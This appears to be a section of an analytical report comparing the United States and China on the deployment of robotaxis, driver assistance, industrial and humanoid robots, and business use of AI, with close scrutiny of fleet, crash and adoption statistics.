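|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | More than 3,600 (September 2026) | 13 US metropolitan areas | 4.08 million in California, July to September 2026 | 271.3 million miles by June 2026 | Completed rides with no driver; miles with no driver |
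| Tesla | 1,507 registered in Texas (November 2026) | 7 US markets | – | 3.1 million miles, 22 January to 18 October 2026 | Miles with no safety monitor |
| Baidu Apollo Go | – | 30 cities worldwide (October 2026) | – | 21 million miles, July to September 2026; over 242 million in all | "Autonomous" distance; "fully driverless operational rides" in Shenzhen, as a growth rate only |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 (September 2026) | Paid driverless rides in 4 Chinese cities | – | – | Vehicles and fare revenue |
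| WeRide | About 1,300, of which 1,000 in China (April 2026) | China and abroad | More than 17 per vehicle per day, January to March 2026 | – | Average daily orders per vehicle |

Waymo is secretive about its fleet, so the total is a sum of Bloomberg's estimates for individual cities, which Herger (2026) reports in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. It leaves out a few cities with only dozens of cars. Waymo's California rides are better documented because the state's regulator collects data on them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 51,000 rides a day for September, about 50% more than a year earlier.

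Baidu (2026) gave no ride total for the third quarter, but reported that driverless rides in Shenzhen grew by about 170 percent from the second quarter. Its distance figure is more useful. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, while Waymo's drove 54 million in California alone. Baidu's "autonomous" kilometres may also include some with a safety driver on board. In his opening statement in Baidu (2025), chief executive Robin Li said Apollo Go had "significantly accelerated" its driverless operations, but his 2026 statement doesn't mention robotaxis.

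We can only guess how many rides Apollo Go gives. In California, Waymo's cars have a rider on board for about 52 percent of their miles, and the average ride is 4.25 miles. If the same figures held for Apollo Go, it would have given about 2.6 million rides in the quarter, or 28,000 a day. WeRide's *WRD 3.0 Becomes China’s First Four-Time Urban Intelligent Driving Champion* (2026) gives 17 orders per vehicle. If every WeRide and Pony.ai car gave 17 rides a day, the two companies would add about 69,000 daily rides, for a Chinese total of about 97,000. Waymo's whole fleet would give about 87,000 at its California rate of roughly 24 rides per car. These totals are far too rough to rank the countries, but they show no large Chinese lead, even though China has about four times as many people.

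Vehicle counts can also mislead. In June, Austin officials counted roughly 50 Tesla robotaxis and more than 250 Waymo robotaxis operating in the city, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). By November, Tesla had passed Waymo on the Texas state register, with 1,507 vehicles to 1,321. But Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out that a registered car may not be carrying anyone. Tesla's driverless cars took almost nine months to drive 3.1 million miles, a distance Waymo's cars in California cover in about nine days.

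Pony.ai is growing quickly. am730's *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%* gives the size of its fleet at the end of September, and Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026) reports a target of 3,500 vehicles in 20 cities by the end of the year. Pony.ai lost more than $100 million in the third quarter on revenue of $44.6 million. WeRide's operating loss in the first quarter was almost four times its revenue. WeRide also expects to deploy 200,000 autonomous vehicles with the computer maker Lenovo over five years, which is about 150 times its present robotaxi fleet, and I would give that number the same weight as any other target.

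Waymo also has a cost problem, because nearly half of its California miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41 percent in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing for new areas.

### Driver assistance in private cars

According to official Chinese figures for 2025, roughly six in ten new passenger cars had level 2 driver assistance. The US government publishes no equivalent figures, so a direct comparison of sales is impossible.

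Even a matching series would group very different products together as level 2. Many ordinary American cars have a level 2 system as standard equipment that keeps the car in its lane on a motorway. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can stop at traffic lights, turn left across a busy junction and navigate to a destination, but it is also level 2 because the driver has to supervise.

China's advantage is probably that its carmakers sell the more capable systems at low prices. In February 2025 BYD announced that it would put a driver-assistance package on nearly all its models, including a hatchback that cost less than $10,000. DSHR's Blog (2026) reports that lidar, a laser sensor once too expensive for private cars, is now standard on most Chinese electric cars. This is diffusion in Jeffrey Ding's sense, and no government had to set a target penetration rate for it, because Chinese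 carmakers are in a fierce price war and need features to advertise.

Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away until the car signals them to take over, were a negligible share of new sales in both China and the United States as of December 2025. Mercedes-Benz has offered a level 3 system in California and Nevada for slow motorway traffic. China approved its first two level 3 models only that month, for fleets rather than ordinary buyers.

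### How a car drives itself

In January 2026 a child ran into a street in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked car. A Waymo car detected the child and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child, who had minor injuries, according to Waymo and the federal regulator, as reported in CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

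In the traditional design, a self-driving car uses three software modules to respond to a child near the road. A perception module finds the objects around the car and labels one of them a pedestrian. A prediction module estimates where the pedestrian will be in the next few seconds, and a planning module chooses a path and speed that avoid that position. Engineers can test each module separately, and after a crash they can see whether the software missed the child or misjudged the child's speed. But each module passes on only a summary. If the perception module outputs "pedestrian" and leaves out that the child is looking at a ball in the road, the planning module can't use that clue.

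An end-to-end system replaces the modules with one neural network, which takes in the sensor readings and produces a path. It learns mostly from recordings of people driving, so it can use clues that no engineer thought to list. It also copies the drivers' bad habits, and its mistakes are much harder to trace. Many companies now combine the two designs by having a large network propose a path and separate software check it for collisions.

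Companies also disagree about sensors. Waymo combines lidar, radar and cameras, while Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone (Boshouwers, *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*). Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A camera-only system has to estimate distance from images, and low sun or fog can blind its cameras. Elon Musk has called lidar "a fool's errand". He originally objected partly to its price, which Chinese manufacturers have since brought down.

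The newest self-driving designs borrow heavily from frontier models. A vision-language-action model starts as a language model that can also process images, and is then trained to produce movements as well as words. In principle it can already interpret a handwritten "road closed" sign, because its training text covered roadworks. Waymo built a research model of this kind, EMMA, on Google's Gemini in 2024. Engineers can also use a world model to simulate dangers that a fleet seldom meets, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, and see what would result from each action the car might take.

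Training also resembles that of a chatbot. The model first imitates recorded human driving, then improves by trial and error in simulation. This takes place in data centres, so Chinese carmakers need the same scarce chips as Chinese AI laboratories. The chip in the car only has to run the finished model, but must do so quickly. At 100 kilometres an hour a car moves almost three metres in a tenth of a second, so it cannot wait for an answer from a distant server. Developers therefore shrink the model to run in the car. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker that designs its own car chips, said in 2025 that it was training a model with 72 billion parameters and distilling it into smaller versions for its cars. Distillation is also the technique at issue between American and Chinese laboratories, but XPeng is distilling a model it owns.

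People still assist robotaxis remotely. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides. They generally advise the software. Tesla also lets remote operators drive its robotaxis, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026) describes two crashes in Austin that happened while remote operators were driving. In one, the operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence.

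### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the best safety evidence of any robotaxi company. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted its comparison of 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. Waymo reported 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, whoever was at fault.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in five urban areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes. The intervals are approximate because they treat crashes as random events and the human rate as exact.

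| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The human baseline comes from police records of passenger vehicle crashes on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo adjusts it to match the streets its cars use most, because a taxi spends more time in busy districts than the average car does. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82 percent.

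The comparison excludes freeways, which Waymo stopped using altogether for more than two months in 2026. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. Deaths are too rare to judge separately, since human drivers would cause only about three over this distance at the American average of a little over one per 100 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reports in its own study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. That figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), so the true reduction could plausibly be between 59 and 75 percent. IIHS also found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure of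 82 percent, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). However, IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, and IIHS's chief research officer appears among the safety research partners on Waymo's website.

The figures for single cities are much less dependable. Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes in California is in San Francisco, at 90 percent, compared with 65 percent in Los Angeles. IIHS, which counted all police-reportable crashes, found a larger reduction in Los Angeles (71 percent) than in San Francisco (35 percent). In Austin, it found 4 percent more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

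*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS research paper, reports in its abstract that Waymo's vehicles were hit from behind at a rate 40 percent below that of human drivers. This result is also evidence against the common suspicion that robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them.

### Tesla's record, and China's silence

Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, described in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), lists no injuries or airbag deployments in 3.1 million driverless miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If that estimate is right, robotaxis only as safe as human drivers would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having no injury crashes. But with so few miles, the result is also compatible with a true injury crash rate of around 40 percent of the human one, and it is weak evidence about serious injuries.

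It also matters which miles Tesla counts. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), written partly with AI, says Tesla's total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor or by test cars. The federal file holds 43 reports of crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis, most of which happened at walking pace or slower. CBS News found two crashes with minor injuries in 2025, before the period Tesla's report covers.

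Some critics use an even less suitable measure. Boshouwers reports a calculation by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crash once per 55,000 miles and human drivers once per 200,000, a rate almost four times as high for the robotaxis. DSHR's Blog puts it at about three times. But robotaxi companies have to report contacts so minor that a human driver might never mention them. The California regulator counts any contact, and its data show that Waymo had 6 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, or one per 167,000 miles. That rate is slightly worse than Electrek's figure for human drivers, though Waymo's cars injure people far less often than human drivers do.

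Statistics for level 2 driving are even harder to interpret. Tesla concedes that its comparison with the US average rests on "necessary and unavoidable assumptions" and prefers to compare its cars using FSD with its cars driven by hand. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and they take over when it gets into trouble, so alert drivers improve the software's record by preventing crashes.

American companies must report automated-driving crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports and can order a recall, but Tesla kept its descriptions of robotaxi crashes secret until 2026. Companies don't have to publish their mileage in the same detail. Crash rates can't be calculated without it, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate one only for Waymo. Its researchers also had to read each description to classify the crashes,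 which they say is unsustainable as fleets grow.

Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for self-driving vehicles in China. Baidu claims "an outstanding safety record" over more than 390 million kilometres but gives no number of crashes, and China has no public crash file comparable to NHTSA's. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, may be as safe as Waymo or much less safe.

### Chinese rules, from city pilots to level 3

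Chinese cities usually let companies test first, then carry passengers, then remove the safety driver, and each city issues its own permits. Shenzhen adopted the first detailed local law on self-driving vehicles in 2022. The process is still gradual. Pony.ai sells driverless rides in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but on 30 November 2026 it had only just received permission to test its newest robotaxi in Changsha (*Pony AI Aktie*, 2026).

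The central government followed in November 2023, when four ministries set up a national pilot for level 3 and level 4 vehicles. In mid-2024 they chose nine groups of carmakers and fleet operators to take part.

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing three students. According to Xiaomi, driver assistance had been steering the car at 116 kilometres an hour, or about 32 metres a second, as it approached roadworks. The car warned the driver, who took over and braked, but it hit the barrier a few seconds after the warning. The crash illustrates a danger of level 2 systems, which require drivers to stay ready for an emergency while leaving them almost nothing to do.

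The industry ministry called in carmakers the following month. It told them not to exaggerate in their advertising or test unfinished features on customers through software updates. They had to drop terms such as "autonomous driving" for level 2 systems. The ministry later drafted compulsory safety standards for driver assistance. But the level 3 programme continued, and in December 2025 the ministry approved a Changan car for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres an hour and an Arcfox for certain roads in Beijing at up to 80.

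Beijing therefore limited what carmakers could claim in the same year that it allowed a few of them to do more. That fits the AI Plus opinions' tolerance for trial and error, but it also shows that this tolerance has limits when people die.

### American permits and the ban on Chinese software

American states decide who may operate a driverless car, and their rules differ widely. California requires one permit from its motor-vehicle department and another from the utilities commission to carry paying passengers. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties. Texas allowed driverless cars with few conditions for years and now keeps a register of authorised vehicles.

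Tesla's rides in San Francisco need a safety driver, while Waymo, which has permits that Tesla lacks, carries passengers there without a driver. TecnoAndroid attributes Tesla's need for a safety driver to the law there, but Waymo's driverless service shows that the law can't be the full explanation.

The federal government sets standards for the vehicles themselves. Waymo had to recall more than 1,200 cars in 2025 over software that let them run into gates and chains, CBS News reports. The government has also closed the U.S. market to Chinese competitors. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned connected cars that use automated-driving or communications software from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. Restrictions on communications hardware begin with model year 2030.

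Because of the ban, American passengers can't choose between Waymo and Apollo Go, and the Chinese companies have to expand elsewhere. Baidu has a driverless service in Dubai and is testing in London, while WeRide carries passengers in Singapore. The two industries are still connected. About a third of Waymo's registered vehicles in Texas are Ojais, which the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds and Waymo fits with its own driving system.

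### Whether driving helps with robots and general models

Several of the Chinese scientists CSET cites expect artificial general intelligence to come from machines that act in the world. If they are right, China's millions of cars with driver assistance could help develop it, because each can record what a driver saw and did.

There is some support for the idea that self-driving technology carries over to robots. Cars and robots increasingly use the same kinds of model, and a world model that predicts that objects fall and people walk around obstacles should be useful in a warehouse as well as on a road. Tesla and XPeng both develop humanoid robots and say they reuse technology from their cars. Car and robot projects can certainly share chips, simulation tools and engineers. China's cheap lidar is also useful for robots that have to navigate.

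The driving recordings seem less valuable for training robots. Driving mostly requires controlling steering and speed while avoiding contact with other objects. A robot that packs eggs has to control many joints and judge how hard to squeeze, and motorway footage contains no information about either. Road data should help most with machines that resemble cars, such as delivery robots, and least with robot hands. A company could test this by training two otherwise identical robot models, one with driving data and one without, and comparing their performance. No carmaker seems to have published such a comparison.

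So far, there is little evidence that running self-driving cars helps a company build leading general models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek built theirs without a fleet. Baidu has run robotaxis for years, but the best recent result it claims for its newest language model is second place among open models on one web-programming leaderboard. Baidu's example is only suggestive, since other factors may have held it back. At Alphabet, the clearest documented transfer of technology was from general models to cars, when Waymo built its driving model EMMA on Gemini.

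Advances in general models may help self-driving cars more than work on self-driving cars helps general models. If so, a country that neglected frontier models in favour of vehicles could eventually fall behind in vehicles too, unless it could get the models from somebody else. Chinese carmakers have little trouble getting them at present, because Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish capable models that anyone can adapt.

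## Robots and AI in factories

China installs about nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States, but the two countries install almost the same number per manufacturing worker. Most of these robots repeat a fixed motion without using AI. There is much less evidence about AI in factories than about robot numbers, and it comes mainly from what companies publish about their own projects.

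### Counting robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, collects data from nearly all the world's suppliers of industrial robots. The installation figures below are from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. The stock figures are from IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) and Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025). The density figures are from IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas*. The last row is calculated from the others.

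| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 |
| Share of world installations in 2025 | 59% | 6% |
| Robots in use, end of 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 |
| Robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | 166 | 307 |
| Robots installed in 2025 per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 29 | 30 |

Many articles still say that China has more robots per worker than America, based on an older figure of 567 per 10,000 from IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots*. IFR has since switched to updated labour data from China's statistics bureau. The number of robots stayed the same, but the implied number of manufacturing workers rose from about 36 million to about 122 million. The earlier count probably left out many people in small private firms. The average now includes small workshops, though a big car plant in Hefei may well be as automated as one in Michigan.

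The number of robots in use is also an estimate. The IFR has traditionally assumed that a robot works for 12 years, so the total could still include a robot that a bankrupt factory scrapped after five years.

China's lead in installations is older than its current AI policy. In 2011 China and the United States installed similar numbers of robots, according to IntelliNews' *New industrial robots installed per year*. By 2023, two years before AI Plus, Chinese installations had grown twelvefold to 276,000 a year, while American installations had risen from 21,000 to 38,000. In IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026), the federation's president credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years earlier. The same release mentions a labour shortage, which would have pushed factories to install robots even without a strategy.

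### Why a robot isn't necessarily AI

A technician usually programs a welding arm by guiding it through a series of points with a handheld controller. The arm stores the points and repeats them, perhaps for years. If a car door arrives 5 centimetres out of place, a basic arm will weld the wrong spot because it can't detect the error. Such an arm still counts as an industrial robot, since the usual definition requires a reprogrammable arm with at least three axes and doesn't mention learning or perception.

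Some robots use AI. An arm with a camera and a trained neural network can pick mixed parts out of a bin, which no fixed motion could do. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts it as one robot, the same as a welding arm that repeats a set path. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59 percent of new robots worldwide handle materials or load and unload other machines, and 16 percent weld or solder. Fixed motions are enough for much of that work, but the categories don't show how much.

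Robot installation counts also exclude AI software that runs outside robots, such as a program that plans a factory's production for the week, even though it could save more money than a row of robots. The counts are good evidence of how much a country is automating physical work and of who has the customers and suppliers to put AI into robots later, but they are poor evidence of how much AI is in use now.

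### What AI does in a factory

In visual inspection, a camera photographs each part, and a network trained on labelled pictures of good and bad parts estimates whether it has a flaw. Xiaomi, which makes cars as well as phones, uses X-ray images and a vision model to check large aluminium castings. Its founder, Lei Jun, said in November 2025 that the system takes under two seconds, works ten times as fast as people and is more than five times as accurate. He didn't specify whether "accurate" referred to missed flaws or false alarms, which cost a factory very different amounts. Ford has built a cheaper system from smartphones on 3D-printed stands, which watch for badly fitted parts. Business Insider reported in 2025 that it was running at nearly 700 stations in North America, though that figure doesn't measure how many defects it caught. Ford also set an American record for recalls that year,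 although many of them involved cars it had built earlier.

Predictive maintenance uses readings such as vibration, temperature and motor current to estimate when a machine will fail, so that staff can repair it during a planned stop. General Motors said in 2017 that it had connected about a quarter of its 30,000 robots to such a system and had avoided about 100 failures in two years, or roughly one a year for every 150 connected robots. The figure is believable but can't be confirmed directly, because some of the parts GM replaced might have lasted. One of the better-documented Chinese cases is on the railways. Engineers at the national operator reported in 2024 that minor track faults on high-speed lines had fallen by 80 percent in a year, after AI began sorting the inspection data. They didn't separate the effect of AI from that of other maintenance improvements.

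Scheduling means deciding which order goes to which production line and when. Lenovo's largest laptop factory, in Hefei, has 43 assembly lines, and its planners used to spend six hours on a schedule. Lenovo's researchers trained a system by reinforcement learning and gave it rules that excluded impossible plans. They reported in an operations-research journal in 2022 that scheduling took 30 minutes, the backlog of orders had fallen by 20 percent and the rate of fulfilled orders had improved by 23 percent. They also credited the system with $2.69 billion of extra revenue in 2020, which is harder to accept because the pandemic had created a worldwide rush for laptops. In America, researchers from Dow and Carnegie Mellon University tested a similar method on a chemical plant's scheduling problem in 2020, though only in simulation. It beat simple versions of the standard mathematical approach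 and roughly matched a better one.

AI can also control the robot itself. In November 2025 the Shanghai company AgiBot announced that robots on a pilot line at Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer, could learn a new task through minutes of practice rather than weeks of programming by engineers. The same month the Californian company Figure published results from a BMW plant in South Carolina, where its robot had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. Figure said the robot placed over 99 percent of parts correctly in each shift. At that pace the robot would load about 720 parts in a ten-hour shift, so it could still make up to seven mistakes per shift, any of which might stop the line.

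Nearly all these numbers come from a company that made or bought the system. A journal reviewed Lenovo's paper, but the company's own staff wrote it. Companies also seldom announce the projects they abandon. If 100 factories tried AI inspection and 20 kept it, the public would mostly hear about the 20. Case studies can show that a use is possible and roughly how it works, but not what result is typical, let alone which country gets more out of AI.

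Some independent evidence for America comes from Kristina McElheran, Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, who used Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. They found that productivity tended to fall after a firm adopted AI, particularly at older firms, and that the gains came later. The data predates current models, but the reasons for the dip, such as retraining staff and reorganising work, probably still apply. A Chinese factory that installs AI to meet a target under the manufacturing plan could go through the same dip and still count as a success if progress is measured by the number of systems installed.

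### Humanoid robots

China leads in humanoid robots by a wide margin, but the market is still very small. The research firm Omdia estimated worldwide shipments in 2025 at about 13,000, while its competitor IDC estimated 18,000. Omdia ranked AgiBot first with 5,168. Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, disputed this, saying it had shipped more than 5,500. The American makers Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics shipped about 150 each by Omdia's count. Even IDC's higher estimate is only about 3 percent of the number of ordinary industrial robots that factories installed that year.

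Factories are a minority of the buyers of humanoid robots. According to the prospectus for its share listing, Unitree earned nearly three-quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from research and education, and only about a tenth from industrial uses. Other humanoids go to shops, exhibitions and rental companies that supply dancing robots for events. UBTech, in Shenzhen, focuses more on factories, but several of its largest orders in 2025 came from centres that use the robots to record training data.

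Factories that have tried humanoid robots mostly give them simple work. A UBTech executive told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. Elon Musk told investors that January that Tesla's Optimus wasn't yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's own factories. Both were promoting their own companies' robots, so these admissions are more believable than most claims in this field.

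In November 2025 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman said China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She worried that large numbers of near-identical robots would crowd the market and leave less room for research. The shipment figures support her concern. If AgiBot and Unitree sold about 10,700 robots between them, the other makers sold somewhere between 15 and 50 each on average, even if all the remaining robots were Chinese.

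Videos of robots doing somersaults and kung fu show real achievements in balance and motor design. But a team can film a routine many times and publish the best attempt, and a rehearsed dance doesn't require the robot to recognise or handle anything. In 央广网's *新安装量达35.4万台，中国保持全球最大工业机器人市场的地位* (2026), Song Bin, a vice-president of the Chinese robot maker Rokae, contrasts these displays with factories' need for a machine that keeps working at a set pace and that staff can maintain. He is right about the difference, though he is also promoting his company's arm, which has a certified average of 80,000 hours between failures, or about nine years of continuous running.

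### Who has the better robot models

American laboratories began much of the current work on general robot models, which are vision-language-action models like those in the newest self-driving designs. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics on its Gemini models, and Nvidia publishes a family of models called GR00T for other companies to adapt. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, has probably been the most influential. In November 2025 it reported that one of its models had learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and folding laundry, the robots' output more than doubled and their failure rate fell by about half.

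Chinese companies seem to be level with American ones or close behind. RoboChallenge, a test run by a Chinese robotics company with the American platform Hugging Face, gives every model the same 30 tabletop tasks on real robots, with ten attempts at each. In January 2026 a model from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI took first place with 151 successes in 300 attempts, compared with 128 for π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence. If the two models were equally good, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 17, so the result is only suggestive. It may matter more that the best model failed about half the time at jobs like arranging objects on a table.

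Physical Intelligence had also published π0.5's weights, so any Chinese robot maker could download them and build on them. The release of open models is less one-sided in robotics than in language models.

### Whether factories improve the models

The most ambitious claim about Chinese factories is that they could make up for the country's shortage of chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes two cycles that reinforce each other. In the digital cycle, Chinese developers release cheap open models, many people use and modify them, and the developers learn from the results. In the physical cycle, factories, logistics networks and robots use these models and generate data about the real world, which improves the models. American export controls target the digital cycle by limiting chips, but Luong argues that they are poorly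 suited to stopping the physical one.

The first step, that cheap models help bring AI into factories, is plausible but easy to overstate. Luong reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although they scored equally on the Artificial Analysis index. Alibaba's Qwen models also had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, but these can include student projects, so the count doesn't measure industrial use. Token prices hardly matter for a system that checks castings, because it usually runs a small specialised vision network and most of the cost is in cameras, integration and staff time. Lenovo's scheduler was already working before ChatGPT was released. Cheap language models should help more with reading maintenance logs, answering workers' questions and writing control software.

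Factories produce enormous amounts of data, but much of it is repetitive, and a well-run factory has few of the rare failures that are most useful for training a model. A robot that makes one weld a minute for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, will produce 288,000 recordings, nearly all of them the same. On a line that makes 5,000 parts a day with one flaw in every 10,000, an inspection network gets one new picture of a flaw every two days.

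Chinese robot developers don't seem to get the training data they need from ordinary factories. AgiBot collected more than a million recordings with about 100 robots at a purpose-built site in Shanghai, where people guided the robots through tasks in mock homes, shops and workplaces. Local governments are paying for similar centres, including one in Zigong, Sichuan, for which UBTech won a contract worth about 159 million yuan. These centres would give China an advantage if the recordings prove useful. But that advantage would not come from the mechanism in Luong's paper, because the data comes from paying people to demonstrate tasks and would exist even if no factory had adopted AI.

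Data sharing is probably the weakest step. When a factory downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer never sees what the factory does with it. This privacy is one reason open-weight models appeal to manufacturers, but it also makes it harder for developers to get data back. Luong points out that Beijing has made data an official "factor of production" and lets companies list it as an asset on their balance sheets. That gives a manufacturer a reason to catalogue its data and perhaps sell it, but also a reason not to give it away, especially when the data would show a competitor how to run the process. The manufacturing plan's target of 100 high-quality industrial datasets suggests that officials don't expect sharing to happen by itself.

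A company that owns both the factory and the AI team can mostly avoid the problem of negotiating for factory data. Xiaomi can train its own vision model on X-rays of its castings without negotiating with anyone, and Tesla could do the same in America. RAND found that Chinese AI companies belong to diversified business groups more often than American ones do, so this arrangement should be more common in China. Its benefits would stay mostly inside each group.

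The best evidence that robot and factory data improves models comes from narrow tasks. Physical Intelligence's results show that a robot can get much better at a task by learning from its own practice, and AgiBot claims something similar for the Longcheer line. Nobody seems to have shown that factory recordings make a general language model better at anything else. A reading of 74 degrees from a pump in Hunan means little without a record of which pump it was and what happened next, and many factories don't record that in a form another company could use. Luong is cautious too, saying that the data "may compound" into advantages.

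Her point about export controls could be right even if the cycle turns out to be weak. Robot models are small compared with language models. Physical Intelligence's first one had 3.3 billion parameters, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a trillion. Smugglers or Huawei can easily supply enough chips for a Chinese company to train a model the size of Physical Intelligence's. If robot models stay that small, chip controls will hold back China's robots much less than its chatbots.

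## How widely AI is used in each country

It is unclear whether China leads the United States in AI use. China has more people using generative AI than the United States has people, but a smaller share of its population seems to use it, and the two countries' figures for use by companies aren't comparable. Chinese developers earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, largely because they charge much less.

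### Why use might matter more than invention

Much of the case for putting applications first comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. He argues that a general-purpose technology, which can improve almost any industry as electricity did, shifts the balance between great powers as it spreads through their economies over decades. A country whose ordinary firms adopt the technology sooner may gain more than the country that invents it or dominates the newest industry built on it.

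Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. Britain rose in the first by using iron machinery in many trades. In the second, Germany had the strongest chemical industry and much of the best science, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of its economy. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to American firms of all kinds using computers more thoroughly.

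He thinks the successful countries had many people with ordinary engineering skills. Britain had plenty of mechanics who could install and repair a machine. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers and, later, computer scientists, while common standards let firms use one another's parts and methods. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he also stresses decentralised systems, which he says helped America win the Cold War.

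China does poorly by this standard. Ding (2023) made this argument to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission and developed it in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding 2024). A country can produce many patents and papers while most of its firms work as they did before. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) compares China to the Soviet Union of the 1960s and says Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. If that is right, AI Plus is an attempt to fix a weakness, and people are wrong to cite it as proof of a Chinese strength.

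The figures for robots per manufacturing worker used to be evidence against Ding, but the revised figures support him, which shows how easily the evidence can change.

The most serious objection is that the theory leaves out politics. Drezner's essay in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is titled "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". A government can make its state companies adopt a technology, pay for it or ban it, regardless of what colleges teach. A commentary from Harvard Kennedy School describes how this might work in China's favour. It argues that spreading AI through physical industry takes four things, all of which China has: state-backed investors, a large home market, manufacturers willing to try robots and AI agents on the factory floor, and central guidance passed down through local governments.

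The objection is a good one for installation, which a state can speed up, but it is weaker for useful adoption, because someone in the factory still has to make the system work. Generative AI may need fewer specialists than earlier technologies did, because anyone who can type can use a chatbot. Ding's argument about skills therefore probably applies better to a steel mill than to an office.

### What companies report

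Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have recently used AI. In July 2026, 22 percent said they had.

That number depends heavily on what the bureau asks. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. It then asked about AI in any business function, and about 18 percent said yes. A plumbing firm that uses a chatbot only to write its adverts would count as a user only under the second question. On that question, use has since risen by about a fifth, to 22 percent. Comparing the 22 percent with the old 10 percent would overstate the growth, because the two figures answer different questions.

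China doesn't seem to publish an equivalent, but international polls of managers cover both countries and tend to put China ahead. In 2024 the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes polled 1,600 decision-makers around the world. Eighty-three percent of the Chinese respondents said their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of the Americans.

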